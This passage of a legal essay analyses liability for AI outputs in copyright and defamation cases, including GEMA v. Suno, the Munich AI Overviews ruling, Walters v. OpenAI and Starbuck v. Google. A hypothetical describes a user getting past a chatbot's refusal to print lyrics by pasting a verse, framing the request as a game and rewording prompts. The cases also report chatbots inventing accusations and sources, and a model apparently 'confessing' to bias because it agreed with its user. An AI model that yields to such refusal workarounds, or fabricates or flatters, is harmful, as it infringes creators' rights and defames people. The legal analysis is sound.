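That second case, LG München I (2026), was a much harder test of the exception for provoked outputs. The music generator Suno had produced songs resembling six well-known ones, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". GEMA's staff and lawyers had entered the original lyrics, the title and a musical style, and often repeated the prompt many times. They submitted the prompt for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" 176 times and the prompt for "Mambo No. 5" four times. GEMA said it then chose the output that showed each infringement most strikingly.

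Suno argued that these outputs came mainly from GEMA's prompts and were not attributable to Suno, CMS reports. The court nevertheless ordered Suno to stop reproducing the songs in its outputs. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* describes the prompts as "relatively simple". They included entire lyrics, but the description seems reasonable because GEMA was claiming for the copied music, and the prompts specified no melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. The 176 attempts are harder to explain as ordinary use, although GEMA said that the other attempts had also produced infringing music.

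Together, the two decisions make the developer responsible unless the user does a great deal to obtain the protected material. A user can still be liable for publishing the result, as CMS warns. This risk is one reason some developers offer customers copyright indemnities.

### Watermarks, Ultraman and a Hungarian news article

The English High Court took a similar view of responsibility in a trademark case, *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025). Getty, a picture agency, complained that the image generator Stable Diffusion sometimes produced images with distorted Getty or iStock watermarks. Stability argued that users were responsible because they wrote the prompts. The court disagreed because the watermarks came from the training images, and the company that trained the model could have filtered them out. Stability's argument was particularly weak here because users have little reason to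 ask for a watermark.

The High Court found infringement in only a few examples and called its findings "historic and extremely limited in scope". It did not decide who makes an infringing copy when the output resembles a photograph, because Getty had dropped that copyright claim during the trial, after Stability blocked the relevant prompts. Unlike the Munich court, it held that the model was not itself an infringing copy, because it did not store the photographs.

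Chinese courts have divided responsibility according to what the defendant did. Both leading cases concern Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held a website directly liable for generating pictures of him at users' request, even though it had rented the model from another company. The court ordered the website to prevent further infringing pictures and pay 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) in damages. It did not order the website to delete training data, because the website had not trained the model.

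In a case before the Hangzhou courts, users of a platform uploaded pictures of Ultraman and trained small add-on models, which others could then use to generate more pictures. The courts found that the platform had assisted its users' infringement rather than infringing directly, because the users had supplied the pictures. The platform still had to pay 30,000 yuan (about $4,200), since it should have noticed such a famous character on its service and had not taken reasonable steps. After Cox, an American court would probably reject a contributory claim that rested only on what the platform should have noticed.

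The EU Court of Justice could give one answer for all member states in *Like Company v. Google*. A user asked Google's chatbot to summarize a Hungarian publisher's article about a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton, and the publisher sued over the summary. The Hungarian court asked, among other questions, whether a chatbot's provider reproduces a press article when the user's prompt refers to it and the chatbot's response contains some or all of its text. Because the user identified the article, the ruling could also clarify how much a user must specify before becoming responsible.

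Meese listed the case as pending in late 2025. The Munich judges mentioned it in the OpenAI case but referred no questions of their own, because they thought the law was clear. That seems a little overconfident, since another European court had found related questions hard enough to refer.

### A request for lyrics under both tests

Suppose a user asks a general-purpose chatbot for the lyrics of a recent hit, giving only the title, and the chatbot prints them in full. In the United States, the developer would argue that the user made the copy by requesting it, as Cablevision's customers did when they pressed the record button. The songwriter would answer that the words came from the developer's model, since the user supplied only a title. The songwriter's argument fits the facts better, but to accept it, a court would have to give more weight to the source of the content than the court in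 Cablevision did.

If the developer's argument succeeds, the user is the copier, and the developer is not contributorily liable unless it encouraged people to use the chatbot for infringement. The songwriter could still claim vicarious liability. But if the user only wanted to sing along at home, a court might find the copy to be fair use. The developer would then not be secondarily liable, because there would be no infringement. Under the Munich test, the developer is directly liable because a simple request leaves the developer in control.

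Now suppose the chatbot refuses. The user pastes in the first verse, tells the chatbot to continue it word for word as part of a game, and rewrites the prompt until the rest of the song appears. An American court would have much better evidence that the user selected the song and instigated the copying. The developer could cite the refusals to show that it discouraged infringement. The songwriter could still argue that the remaining verses came from the model.

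In Munich, a court would probably find that this user provoked the output. It would then treat the user as controlling the output, and the developer would not be liable for the answer. The developer could still be liable for the copy inside its model, which the Munich court treats as a separate infringement. However, the songwriter would need to prove that the model contained the lyrics, and the first verse would not be evidence of that because the user typed it in.

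## Whose statement a chatbot's falsehood is

A person whom a chatbot falsely calls a fraudster has to show who made the statement. Common-law courts ask who published it, meaning who communicated it to at least one person other than its subject. Someone who repeats a rumor also publishes it, so in principle a company could be liable whenever its software passes on an accusation. Courts began limiting that principle for automated text in search engine cases years before chatbots.

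### Search results and autocomplete

In *Metropolitan International Schools v. Designtechnica* (2009), Google's search results displayed an extract from forum posts that called a company's distance-learning courses a scam. The English High Court held that Google had not published the extract, because software had picked the words in response to a user's search and no one at Google had played any part. The judge regarded Google as a facilitator, and the company's complaint did not change this because Google was taking steps to block the pages the company had identified.

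Australian courts were less sure. Michael Trkulja, a Melbourne man who had survived a shooting, found his photograph among those of gangland criminals in Google's image results. In 2012 a jury found Google liable, but only for the period after his complaint, and the judge awarded him A$200,000. He sued again over other results and over autocomplete, which suggests how to finish a search. In *Trkulja v. Google* (2018), the High Court of Australia allowed that claim to proceed. It thought Google was arguably a publisher, but that courts should not decide the point without evidence of how the search engine compiles its results.

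Four years later, in *Google v. Defteros*, the same court ruled for Google five to two. A lawyer had asked Google to remove a link to an old newspaper article about criminal charges that prosecutors later dropped, and Google had refused. The majority held that a link only helps the reader reach what the newspaper wrote. The words of the search result were not themselves defamatory, so the decision does not cover a search engine whose own text contains the accusation.

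In 2013, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a case in which Google's autocomplete had added "Scientology" and "fraud" to a businessman's name. The court treated the suggestions as Google's own content because Google's program had formed the word combinations from other users' searches. But the court held that Google normally has to act only once it learns of a possible violation.

The court's 2018 ruling on ordinary search results was more favorable to Google. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* explains that a search engine has to act only after a specific report of a violation that is obvious at first glance, such as child pornography. The court reasoned that people cannot use the internet without search engines, and that a duty to check every page in advance would endanger search engines. A search engine also has no contact with the people who wrote the pages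 and usually cannot find out whether the content is true.

These courts disagreed about whether the operator of a tool that points to other people's words publishes anything, but under most of the rulings the operator is liable, if at all, only after notice. Lawyers call this notice and takedown. The EU's Digital Services Act contains a version for hosts, the services that store what their users post. A host is not liable for illegal content it does not know about, but it must act quickly once it knows. In January 2026 Munich's higher regional court applied similar reasoning to a fake social media profile, finding that the network can be responsible as an indirect contributor once the victim has properly complained (OLG München, *Erfolgreicher Eilantrag gegen Hostprovider wegen eines Fakeprofils*, 2026). This is tolerable for victims partly because someone else wrote the words, and victims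 who can find that person can sue.

### Google's defense in Munich

The Munich publishers whom Google's AI Overview linked to scams had no human author to sue. They presented two of these AI-generated summaries, from searches on January 20 and 26, 2026. Google's autocomplete had suggested the German word for "scam" after the company's name. The first summary accused the publishers of luring customers into subscriptions, and the second said customers had received bills after telephone calls that many of them could not remember. Both cited a law firm's warning about a different business, so the system had apparently combined information about two companies.

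On February 2 the publishers' lawyers sent Google a warning letter, with a copy by email. Google answered that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and pointed them to an online form, which they used. A search on February 10 still produced a similar summary. On February 24 Google asked for more information. Later summaries included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

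German law distinguishes a direct interferer, who causes the harm, from an indirect one, who only contributes to what someone else does. Google argued that it was at most an indirect interferer, because its search engine automatically displayed other people's information without adopting it. It would then have had to act only if notified of an obvious violation. Google said the complaints had not shown one, since it could not know whether the publishers were connected with the other companies. It also produced unfavorable customer reviews of the publishers to show that the summary had some basis.

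### Why the court called the summary Google's own

LG München I rejected this defense partly because of how the summaries were structured. They opened by answering "yes", grouped the accusations under headings such as the features of the alleged scam, and advised readers what to do. None of the linked pages had that structure. This is the weaker part of the reasoning, because accurate summaries also use their own words and order. Grünecker points out that search engines have long organized and summarized information automatically, and doubts that writing it up in sentences should be enough for attribution.

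The court gave more weight to the fact that the summaries contained accusations found in none of the linked pages. This reason is hard to rebut, because if no web page connected the publishers to the disreputable companies, Google was not repeating anyone else's claim.

The judges then explained why the Federal Court of Justice's two rulings did not apply. People need search results to navigate the internet, but they managed without AI summaries and still can. Google can also check a summary by comparing it with the web pages, without contacting their authors. An autocomplete suggestion is part of a question, whereas the summary gave an answer.

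The autocomplete distinction is only partly convincing. The Federal Court of Justice had already treated autocomplete suggestions as Google's own content and still required notice, so calling the summaries Google's own does not by itself make notice unnecessary. An answer beginning with "yes" does more damage than a suggested word, which makes the statement more serious but does not explain why Google should have known it was false.

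The court's concern about victims partly fills this gap. The publishers could not sue the websites, which had never made the accusation. And if Google had to act only on obvious violations, it could ignore any falsehood that took some investigation to expose. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* treats this lack of a remedy as one of the three main grounds for the decision.

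The Munich court left open whether providers of AI summaries are liable without notice, although some accounts conclude that they now are. It denied Google the protections for hosts and search engines and rejected limiting liability to obvious violations, but it also said that a duty to check only after notice may be worth considering. It did not have to decide, because the publishers had complained by email and through Google's form. A later court could therefore require notice and still follow most of the Munich reasoning.

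### Checking the links

At the hearing, Google argued that sensible users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the linked pages. The court replied that being able to disprove a statement does not usually excuse the person who made it. German press law protects people against misleading headlines and teasers that make sense on their own, even if the full article corrects them, because many readers read no further. The court applied the same rule to the summaries, which gave readers no reason to doubt them. It added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

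A clear warning might change this part of the analysis. TCI Law reports that Google's summaries now end with a line in small gray type warning that AI responses may include mistakes, but says it is unclear whether the line was there in January. It doubts that the small warning is enough and recommends a prominent one at the top. Even a prominent warning would be an awkward defense, since readers could not tell which sentence it applied to. Outside court, Google still argues that the summaries reflect information on the web and that people can "dig deeper and verify", according to a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

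### Free speech and proof

German law protects opinions more strongly than factual claims. The court classified the main accusation, that the publisher was known for dubious practices, as an opinion. Speakers do not have to justify their opinions, but an opinion based on false facts gets less protection. This one was based mainly on the invented connection. The court also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight because an algorithm had produced the opinion, so it did not express anyone's conviction. The court regarded AI search as mainly a business activity.

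Google can object that the court treated the words as Google's own when deciding liability but not fully when considering free speech. The two positions are compatible, since a company can be responsible for words that nobody there believes. The court's reasoning is still incomplete, because it weighed Google's interests against the publishers' without separately considering people who search for a company's name to find out whether to trust it.

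Google had to show that the damaging factual claims were probably true, including the claim that the publishers failed to unlock digital content customers had paid for. Customer reviews were not enough, because review sites do not verify what people post. The publishers lost on two points. The court did not think the claim that they worked with a particular debt collection agency was damaging enough to put the burden of proof on Google, and the publishers had not disproved it. They also objected to an accusation that appeared in neither summary, but the court would not prohibit a conclusion that readers might draw for themselves.

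### The order and the appeal

The court ordered Google to stop making the listed statements in the way the two summaries had made them. It can fine Google up to €250,000 for each violation and, if it cannot collect the money, order the detention of Google's managers. Google said that the disputed text had already disappeared after a machine-learning update. The court replied that Google's algorithms might produce it again and that Google had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if they did, the usual way to end such a dispute in Germany. The court also refused to limit the order to Germany. Google must pay 80% of the court costs.

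Google said it would appeal and had one month to do so in the higher regional court. No appeal decision has become public. Under German procedure, disputes over interim injunctions cannot reach the Federal Court of Justice, so that court could review this dispute only after a full trial. Vetrugno expects the court to consider the subject through the appeal from Hamm instead.

### Grok in Hamburg and perfumes in Berlin

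Eight months earlier, the Hamburg Regional Court had issued an interim injunction over a false statement by Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok had told a user on the social network X that the German campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. The court attributed the reply to xAI because it appeared on an account that the company ran in Grok's name. The case was easier than the Munich one because Grok's reply was a public post, and xAI could not point to surrounding search results or to court rulings that protect search engines. The order was also brief, so it gives other courts less reasoning to follow.

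Four days after the Munich decision, LG Berlin II (2026) took a different view of the same Google feature. A perfume distributor complained that when people asked for "scent twins" of its brands, Google's AI listed cheap imitations and linked to their sellers. The court rejected the claim, saying that Google does not steer the content of the text and only provides the technical means for presenting what third parties have written.

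That sentence is hard to reconcile with the Munich court's finding that Google alone influences the algorithms, but the legal tests differ. EU trademark law prohibits using someone else's mark, and the EU Court of Justice has held that use requires active conduct, control over that conduct, and the mark's appearance in the company's own commercial communication. A statement can be Google's own without advertising Google's business. The facts also differ, because the Berlin summaries repeated comparisons from the linked pages, and the distributor expressly said it was not accusing Google of ignoring a complaint.

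### Section 230

American law gives online services more protection than notice and takedown does. Section 230, part of a 1996 statute, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information provided by "another information content provider". The statute defines such a provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. A newspaper's website is therefore protected against a suit over a reader's comment but not over its own article.

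The protection continues even after a complaint. Goldman's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* describes a 2025 California case in which a website refused to remove posts accusing the claimants of protecting scam artists, even though their writer had agreed to take them down. The court held that the website was not liable. The claimants could still sue the writer, but the victim of a chatbot's falsehood may have no one to sue except the chatbot's provider.

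Since many services help shape what their users post, courts often ask whether the service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. The standard example is the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The website, which matched people looking for shared housing, lost protection for a form that required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, because those answers allegedly made the listings discriminatory. It kept protection for a blank box where users could write whatever they liked.

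The test can be strict on companies that work closely with others. In 2025 the Second Circuit refused EZ Lynk, which distributed software for modifying cars, protection at the pleading stage. The government alleged that EZ Lynk had recruited and collaborated with the makers of programs that disable emissions controls. Goldman objects that every app store works with developers to make sure their products function.

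Supporters of protecting AI outputs argue that a model learns from other people's text and responds to a user's prompt, so an AI summary resembles the extracts in a search result. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a Google extract placed the end of an entry about child indecency next to Colin O'Kroley's name, because his unrelated lawsuit came next in a list of cases. The Sixth Circuit held that Section 230 protected Google, even though the extract, unlike the full page, gave a false impression. Supporters also fear that developers could not afford to defend lawsuits over billions of answers, and that small companies would give up first.

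The argument against protection is that the model composes the sentence. O'Kroley's extract contained only words from the page, while the Munich summaries contained a connection that appeared on none of the pages. If a false accusation appears in none of the sources and the user asked a neutral question, it is hard to name "another" provider of it. Being responsible "in part" is enough to lose protection. In a 2025 case that Goldman also covers, a federal judge in California treated the data broker LiveRamp as a creator of the profiles it assembled from information about people. An AI summary is a similar compilation, and it adds new sentences.

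The argument against Section 230 immunity is stronger when the chatbot invents the accusation than when it repeats someone else's. When an AI summary accurately repeats a false claim from a news site, the site supplied what makes the statement defamatory, so the material contribution test would favor the AI company. Likewise, when a user asks a chatbot to turn a made-up accusation into a polished letter, the accusation came from the user. Courts may therefore have to apply Section 230 output by output, which would make it much less useful to developers, who would first have to litigate where each falsehood came from.

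There is little direct authority on whether Section 230 covers text that a chatbot composed, and no American appeals court appears to have decided the question. During oral argument in a 2023 case about YouTube's recommendations, Justice Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content goes beyond choosing or digesting other people's material and would not be protected, but the Supreme Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), a federal judge in California refused to dismiss an Australian businessman's claims over scam advertisements that used his likeness, because the parties disputed how far Meta's own advertising tools had shaped the advertisements.

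Some defendants have not asked courts to decide whether Section 230 protects them. OpenAI won the defamation suit brought by the radio host Mark Walters without relying on Section 230, and the chatbot company Character Technologies relied on free speech instead when it asked a Florida court to dismiss a suit over a teenager's death. The companies may have doubted that the Section 230 defense would work or preferred not to risk an unfavorable precedent. Courts will have more opportunities to rule on it, since Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Google lost its bid to end the activist Robby Starbuck's suit over false AI statements in July 2026.

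### The risk to true warnings

Critics of the Munich ruling worry that it will discourage accurate warnings. TCI Law gives the example of someone who receives a suspicious email and asks Google whether it is a phishing attempt. The safest system for Google would never write anything negative about anyone, and it would be useless to this person. Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, predicts that answer engines will stop naming businesses they cannot clearly identify. That would sometimes prevent errors like the one in Munich, which came from confusing two businesses, but a small company with a common name could disappear from the answers.

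Google faces less financial pressure than one might expect from the €250,000 figure, because it would owe that money only for repeating a statement after a court had prohibited it. For a first falsehood, it could face a court order and legal costs, while a claim for damages would generally require fault. Still, Google earns very little from any single warning, so even modest legal costs could make the warning not worth showing.

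Comparing each summary with its sources, as the Munich court suggested, would have caught the invented connection. But filtering out every claim the sources don't support could also remove much accurate information. According to an analysis by the AI company Oumi, cited by The Decoder, Google's summaries gave the right answer 91% of the time, but the linked pages did not support 56% of those right answers. Xu and colleagues found a much lower rate of unsupported claims, so it is uncertain how much accurate information such a filter would remove.

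Accurate summaries of complaints are a harder problem for the court's reasoning. Suppose fifty customers write on a review site that a shop never delivered their orders, and Google's AI states that the shop fails to deliver. The summary matches its sources, but the Munich court did not accept reviews as proof and held that Google had adopted the reviewers' claims by rewording them. The review site could leave the complaints up until someone reported them, while Google might have to prove them true. Google would have a better case if its AI stated only that reviewers had reported missing orders, and left readers to judge the reviews.

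Notice and takedown also suppresses true statements. A host that receives a complaint can investigate it or simply delete the post, and deleting is easier. The procedure also suits generated text poorly because there is no stored post to delete, and the next answer may repeat the accusation in different words. A company may therefore block a subject altogether. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write the name Brian Hood. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue after the chatbot falsely said he had been convicted for his part in a bribery scandal. He had actually helped expose the scandal, and the block also prevented ChatGPT from naming him when describing that role.

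The option that the Munich court left open would avoid some of this. After a complaint, a provider would have to compare the disputed statement with its sources, even if the error was not obvious, and correct the statement if the sources did not support it. Google's later summaries, which distinguished the publisher from the dubious company, show that a correction need not remove the whole subject. If courts accepted well-sourced reports of customer complaints, a business with a deserved bad reputation could not get a warning removed just by complaining. But a provider would not have to correct a falsehood until its subject found out about it, and a person may never learn what a chatbot told an employer or a landlord in a private conversation.

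## Fault when no person meant the statement

The Munich publishers won their order without proving that anyone at Google was at fault. An American seeking damages for a false statement normally has to prove fault, which is hard when nobody at the company chose the words or saw them.

The other requirements vary a little by state. In Delaware, according to *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), the statement must be defamatory, refer to the claimant, cause injury and reach a third party who understands its defamatory character. To establish fault, a private person must usually prove at least negligence. A public figure must prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Supreme Court adopted this rule in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) to protect public debate. Actual malice does not require spite. The evidence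 of actual malice must be clear and convincing, a stricter standard than the usual one in civil cases.

Some elements of defamation apply as easily to a chatbot as to a newspaper. A false accusation of rape damages a reputation whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. Publication is harder to apply, because a chatbot may write a sentence only once, for one user. The words must also amount to a statement of fact, and AI companies argue that sensible users don't read chatbot answers as statements of fact. Fault is the hardest element. In *Libel by Chatbot?*, Browning (2026), a retired Texas appeals judge, asks whether actual malice means anything when a machine produced the statement. So far, courts have looked for actual malice in the people who run the machine.

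### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a website about guns, was researching a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, against Washington State's attorney general. He pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarized them accurately. He then gave ChatGPT a link to the full complaint. It replied that it had no access to the internet, but after further attempts it produced a summary. This summary said the case concerned embezzlement by Mark Walters, whom it identified as the foundation's treasurer. Walters, a radio host, was not a party to the lawsuit, which had nothing to do with embezzlement.

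Riehl had several reasons to doubt the accusation. He sat on the foundation's board and already had a copy of the complaint. He also received a notice from ChatGPT that its knowledge ended in September 2021, before the lawsuit began. OpenAI told users in its terms not to treat output as "a sole source of truth or factual information", as the American Enterprise Institute's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) reports. Riehl established within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

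Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and OpenAI first argued, among other things, that ChatGPT's output was not publication. The court refused to dismiss the case but gave no reasons, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, so the ruling offers little guidance on that argument. In May 2025, after the parties exchanged evidence, the court granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) describes three separate grounds for that decision.

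The first was that the output did not communicate a defamatory meaning. The court concluded that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. Riehl knew about the lawsuit, had seen ChatGPT invent things and had received several warnings. This part of the ruling therefore offers little guidance on a reader who knows nothing of the subject and has no reason to be suspicious.

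The second ground was fault. Negligence here means doing less than a reasonable publisher with the usual skill and experience would. Walters offered no evidence of what such a publisher would have done, and he did not challenge the OpenAI expert who testified that the company led the industry in reducing false output. He argued instead that OpenAI was careless to release a chatbot it knew would make mistakes. The court answered that this would amount to strict liability, because a developer would be liable for every error however careful it had been.

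Walters also had to prove actual malice, because the court considered him at least a limited-purpose public figure, meaning someone who has joined the public debate on a particular subject. He had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this output would probably be false.

Walters lost on damages as well. He admitted in testimony that the output had not harmed him. The law presumes some harm when a statement falsely accuses a person of a crime, but his admission rebutted the presumption. He could not get punitive damages, partly because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

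*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that Walters's case was too weak to settle the harder questions. If Riehl had believed the accusation and repeated it to the foundation's donors, Walters might have passed the tests of meaning and damage, but he would still have needed evidence of fault. The decision also comes from a single state trial court.

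### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programs, says much more about fault. His account begins in December 2023, when he learned that Google's chatbot Bard was falsely connecting him with a white supremacist. He complained publicly on X and tagged Google's chief executive. A Google employee contacted him the same day, but in February 2024 she wrote that she had been unable to help and had resigned. That month Google merged Bard into its newer AI product, Gemini.

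Google's legal department received letters from Starbuck on July 31 and August 12, 2025. He is suing over 22 later outputs, dated between August 14 and October 17. They include claims that several women had accused him of sexual assault, that he took part in the January 6 Capitol riot, and that he had shot a man in the leg. Some described his treatment of an ex-wife who does not exist. Starbuck says Google's AI also invented sources for its claims. Google does not contend that any of the 22 statements is true.

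On July 24, 2026, Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case. In Delaware, a claim survives the pleading stage if success is "reasonably conceivable", a lower standard than the plausibility that federal courts require. So the decision shows only that Starbuck might be able to prove his case.

Google argued that Starbuck had not said who received the outputs. He had alleged that they reached his children and colleagues, and that two people had approached him about things they had read. He also alleged that, according to the output of Google's AI, it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was asking the court to trust a chatbot he otherwise described as a habitual source of falsehoods. The judge replied that it was at least possible that the system had tracked its users and counted them correctly.

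That figure is very weak evidence. A language model can generate a precise number without counting anything, and a chatbot does not normally have access to other people's conversations. Google's records would be far better evidence, and Starbuck can now ask for them. But even an accurate count would include everyone who received any falsehood about him, whereas he has to prove publication of the particular statements he is suing over.

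The judge thought it unreasonable to require details of every reader when a company publishes to a mass audience, and cited a case about periodicals. The comparison is imperfect because every copy of a magazine contains the same article, while a chatbot generates a new answer each time. A sentence Starbuck saw on his screen may never have appeared on anyone else's, in which case it was not published. The judge acknowledged that Starbuck might later find publication hard to prove.

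### The chatbot's confession and the people behind it

The parties agreed for this motion that Starbuck is a public figure, so he must prove actual malice. His most unusual evidence is another answer from Google's AI, which he alleges admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people with whom Google's executives disagree politically. Google suggested that manipulative prompts had produced this answer. Judge Adams called the theory sensational but would not reject it before seeing evidence, because the AI might be able to examine its own programming and report on it accurately. Calvert's *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (2026) singles out the same theory.

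It is conceivable that Gemini's developers deliberately made it hostile to conservatives, but a model's explanation of its own behavior is a poor guide to what its developers intended. Models also tend to agree with their users, so someone who suspects political bias may well get a confession by asking for one. An internal email telling engineers to make Gemini hostile to conservatives would be real evidence of intent. The alleged confession helped Starbuck reach the stage of asking for such emails, but it is unlikely to persuade a jury without them.

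His letters to Google are more promising, but he has to connect them to the right people. A claimant suing an organization must show that the individuals responsible for the publication had the guilty state of mind. At a newspaper, these would usually be the reporter and the editor. If the editor honestly believed a story, the claimant cannot win just by showing that someone in the advertising department knew it was false.

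Nobody at Google approves each answer, so it is unclear whose knowledge counts. The judge considered the people who police the AI's outputs and said they might include the legal department, since managing such a system is a team effort. Google had argued that lawyers were the wrong people to notify. If the judge's suggestion stands, an AI company will find it hard to avoid knowledge by sending complaints to a department that cannot change the model.

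Judge Adams wrote that the facts would support actual malice if the letters had identified the same 22 statements and reached the responsible staff, who could have stopped the statements but did nothing. The court had not seen the letters, because neither side had filed them. Both letters came before all 22 outputs, so they can have identified those statements only if the AI had also made them earlier.

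The decision leaves open the most basic question, whether a defamation claim over an AI output is viable. Google assumed for its motion that such an output "can be defamatory", and the judge expressly took no position. Google's other arguments concerned publication, actual malice and damages, not Section 230. On damages, the judge found Starbuck's account of his fear and distress sufficient for now. Google can still dispute all of these points once there is evidence.

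### Wolf River's lost contracts

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, has a stronger claim than either man in some respects. In late 2024 its sales staff noticed customers canceling contracts. Former customers said they had read on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. The government had never sued the company. Wolf River says Google's AI summary cited many sources, none of which contained the accusation.

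The company sued Google in March 2025 under its legal name (*LTL LED v. Google*). The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) explains that Wolf River does not appear to be a public figure, so it should need to prove only negligence to recover its actual losses. Unlike Walters, it also has evidence that people read and believed the statement. One customer raised the accusation in March 2025 and then canceled a $150,000 contract, even though the chief executive had said the accusation was false.

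The company claimed $24.7 million in losses for 2024 and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. It will have to show how much of this came from the AI summary rather than from solar customers lost for other reasons.

The courts have spent much of their time on where to hear the case. Google tried to move it from state to federal court in June 2025. In January 2026 a federal judge sent it back because Google had known since March 2025 how much money was at stake and had missed the 30-day deadline. That ruling did not address defamation, and the state court does not appear to have decided since then whether Google is liable. It is therefore still unsettled what a private business must prove about the design of an AI system.

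### Knowing that the system makes mistakes

Walters argued that OpenAI's warnings counted against it, because a company that repeatedly tells users its chatbot produces falsehoods plainly knows that it is circulating them. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* quotes him as saying it was "hard to imagine" a defendant showing more awareness.

The argument that a developer shows actual malice if it knows its model sometimes produces false statements has some support, because the Georgia court's definition of actual malice included awareness of "the likelihood" of circulating false information. But the court required that awareness to concern the specific output, not output in general. This seems right for actual malice. A newspaper knows that some of tomorrow's stories will contain errors, but it doesn't know that any particular story is false. Treating general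 awareness as enough would also punish a developer for measuring its error rate and telling the public about it.

The newspaper comparison is limited because an editor can read a damaging story before printing it, while an AI company has chosen a system in which nobody reads the answers before users see them. This objection to the system's design fits negligence better than actual malice.

### Careless design

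In *Large Libel Models?*, the law professor Eugene Volokh argued that a private person could sue an AI company for negligent design by identifying a reasonable precaution it failed to take. One such precaution might be a program that checks whether a quotation or news article exists before the chatbot presents it as evidence of wrongdoing. Browning recounts that in 2023 ChatGPT generated a sexual harassment accusation against the law professor Jonathan Turley and cited a *Washington Post* article that did not exist. A search for the headline could have caught that error without anyone investigating Turley's conduct.

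A claim that the company should have taken a specific precaution avoids the problem that nobody intended the falsehood, because the fault lies in a choice that people made months earlier. Walters lost with a broader argument, which was an objection to the release of any chatbot that makes mistakes. A claimant who identifies a specific precaution can also say roughly what it would have cost.

A model that abstains more often also gives fewer right answers, as Kalai and colleagues found, and the loss can be considerable. A court would have to decide how many useful answers a company must give up to prevent one false accusation. The court could reasonably require more checking before a chatbot calls a named person a criminal than before it gives the height of a mountain.

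It is also unclear what a company's precautions should be measured against. The Georgia court gave weight to evidence that OpenAI led its industry, but Eric Goldman's blog objects that the biggest company then more or less sets its own standard, and smaller ones may struggle to meet it. Arguments over which industry and which methods to compare would also make lawsuits expensive. It would be better to compare precautions with what was technically available at a reasonable price, since a whole industry can be careless.

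Careful design should not be a complete defense to actual malice either, although the blog reads *Walters* as implying that it is. A company could spend heavily on accuracy and still ignore proof that its chatbot keeps falsely calling a particular woman a murderer.

### Failing to act after a complaint

Notice is the most direct way to show actual malice, because a complaint can tell people at the company that a particular statement is false. When Starbuck sued Google, The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) said that continuing to publish the statements after Google's executives and lawyers knew they were false might be enough. This approach depends on what the company knew, so it avoids Browning's puzzle about whether a model can know or doubt anything.

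James Keene's suit against Google in Illinois shows how the argument could work. Keene went to prison for a drug conspiracy and earned a pardon by helping the FBI gather evidence against a suspected serial killer, Larry Hall. He alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI summaries said he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. The system may have confused him with Hall. Keene complained twice that month and again after another summary in June. According to Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026), Google allegedly apologized each time and called the statements AI errors.

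In September 2026 a federal judge allowed Keene's claim to proceed over three of the four summaries. In an amended complaint filed in October, he alleges that a summary dated June 15, 2026 again described him as serving a life sentence in Butner, North Carolina, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). These are only allegations, and Keene too must prove actual malice. But if they are true, Google admitted the error and then repeated it almost a year later. That would be clearer notice than Starbuck's letters provide, at least until a court has read those letters.

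One objection is that a complaint does not prove a statement false. A company that doubts a complaint in good faith does not know that its chatbot is wrong. An apology like the one Keene describes largely answers this objection, as would a court record showing no conviction, which a company can check in minutes. A dispute over what two people said in private is much harder to resolve.

Notice of one falsehood may not count as notice of the next. Keene now complains that Google also called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin". His earlier complaints were about a life sentence, so Google would not have learned from them that this description was wrong, and it is closer to the truth than the life sentence was. Starbuck has the same difficulty with his 2023 complaints, which concerned different statements by an earlier chatbot, Bard. Judge Adams was willing to consider them because Google had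 merged Bard into Gemini and the two might share a defect, but whether they do has to be shown by evidence.

Fault also requires that the company could have done something about the error. Google argued that Starbuck should have explained how Google could have fixed the problem, but the judge found no authority requiring that explanation at this stage. The question will matter at trial, because engineers who tried hard to correct an error and failed have not obviously acted with reckless disregard. They might still have been able to block the person's name, as happened with Brian Hood. Requiring immediate and perfect correction would bring back the strict liability that the Georgia court rejected.

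### When an accuracy warning defeats a claim

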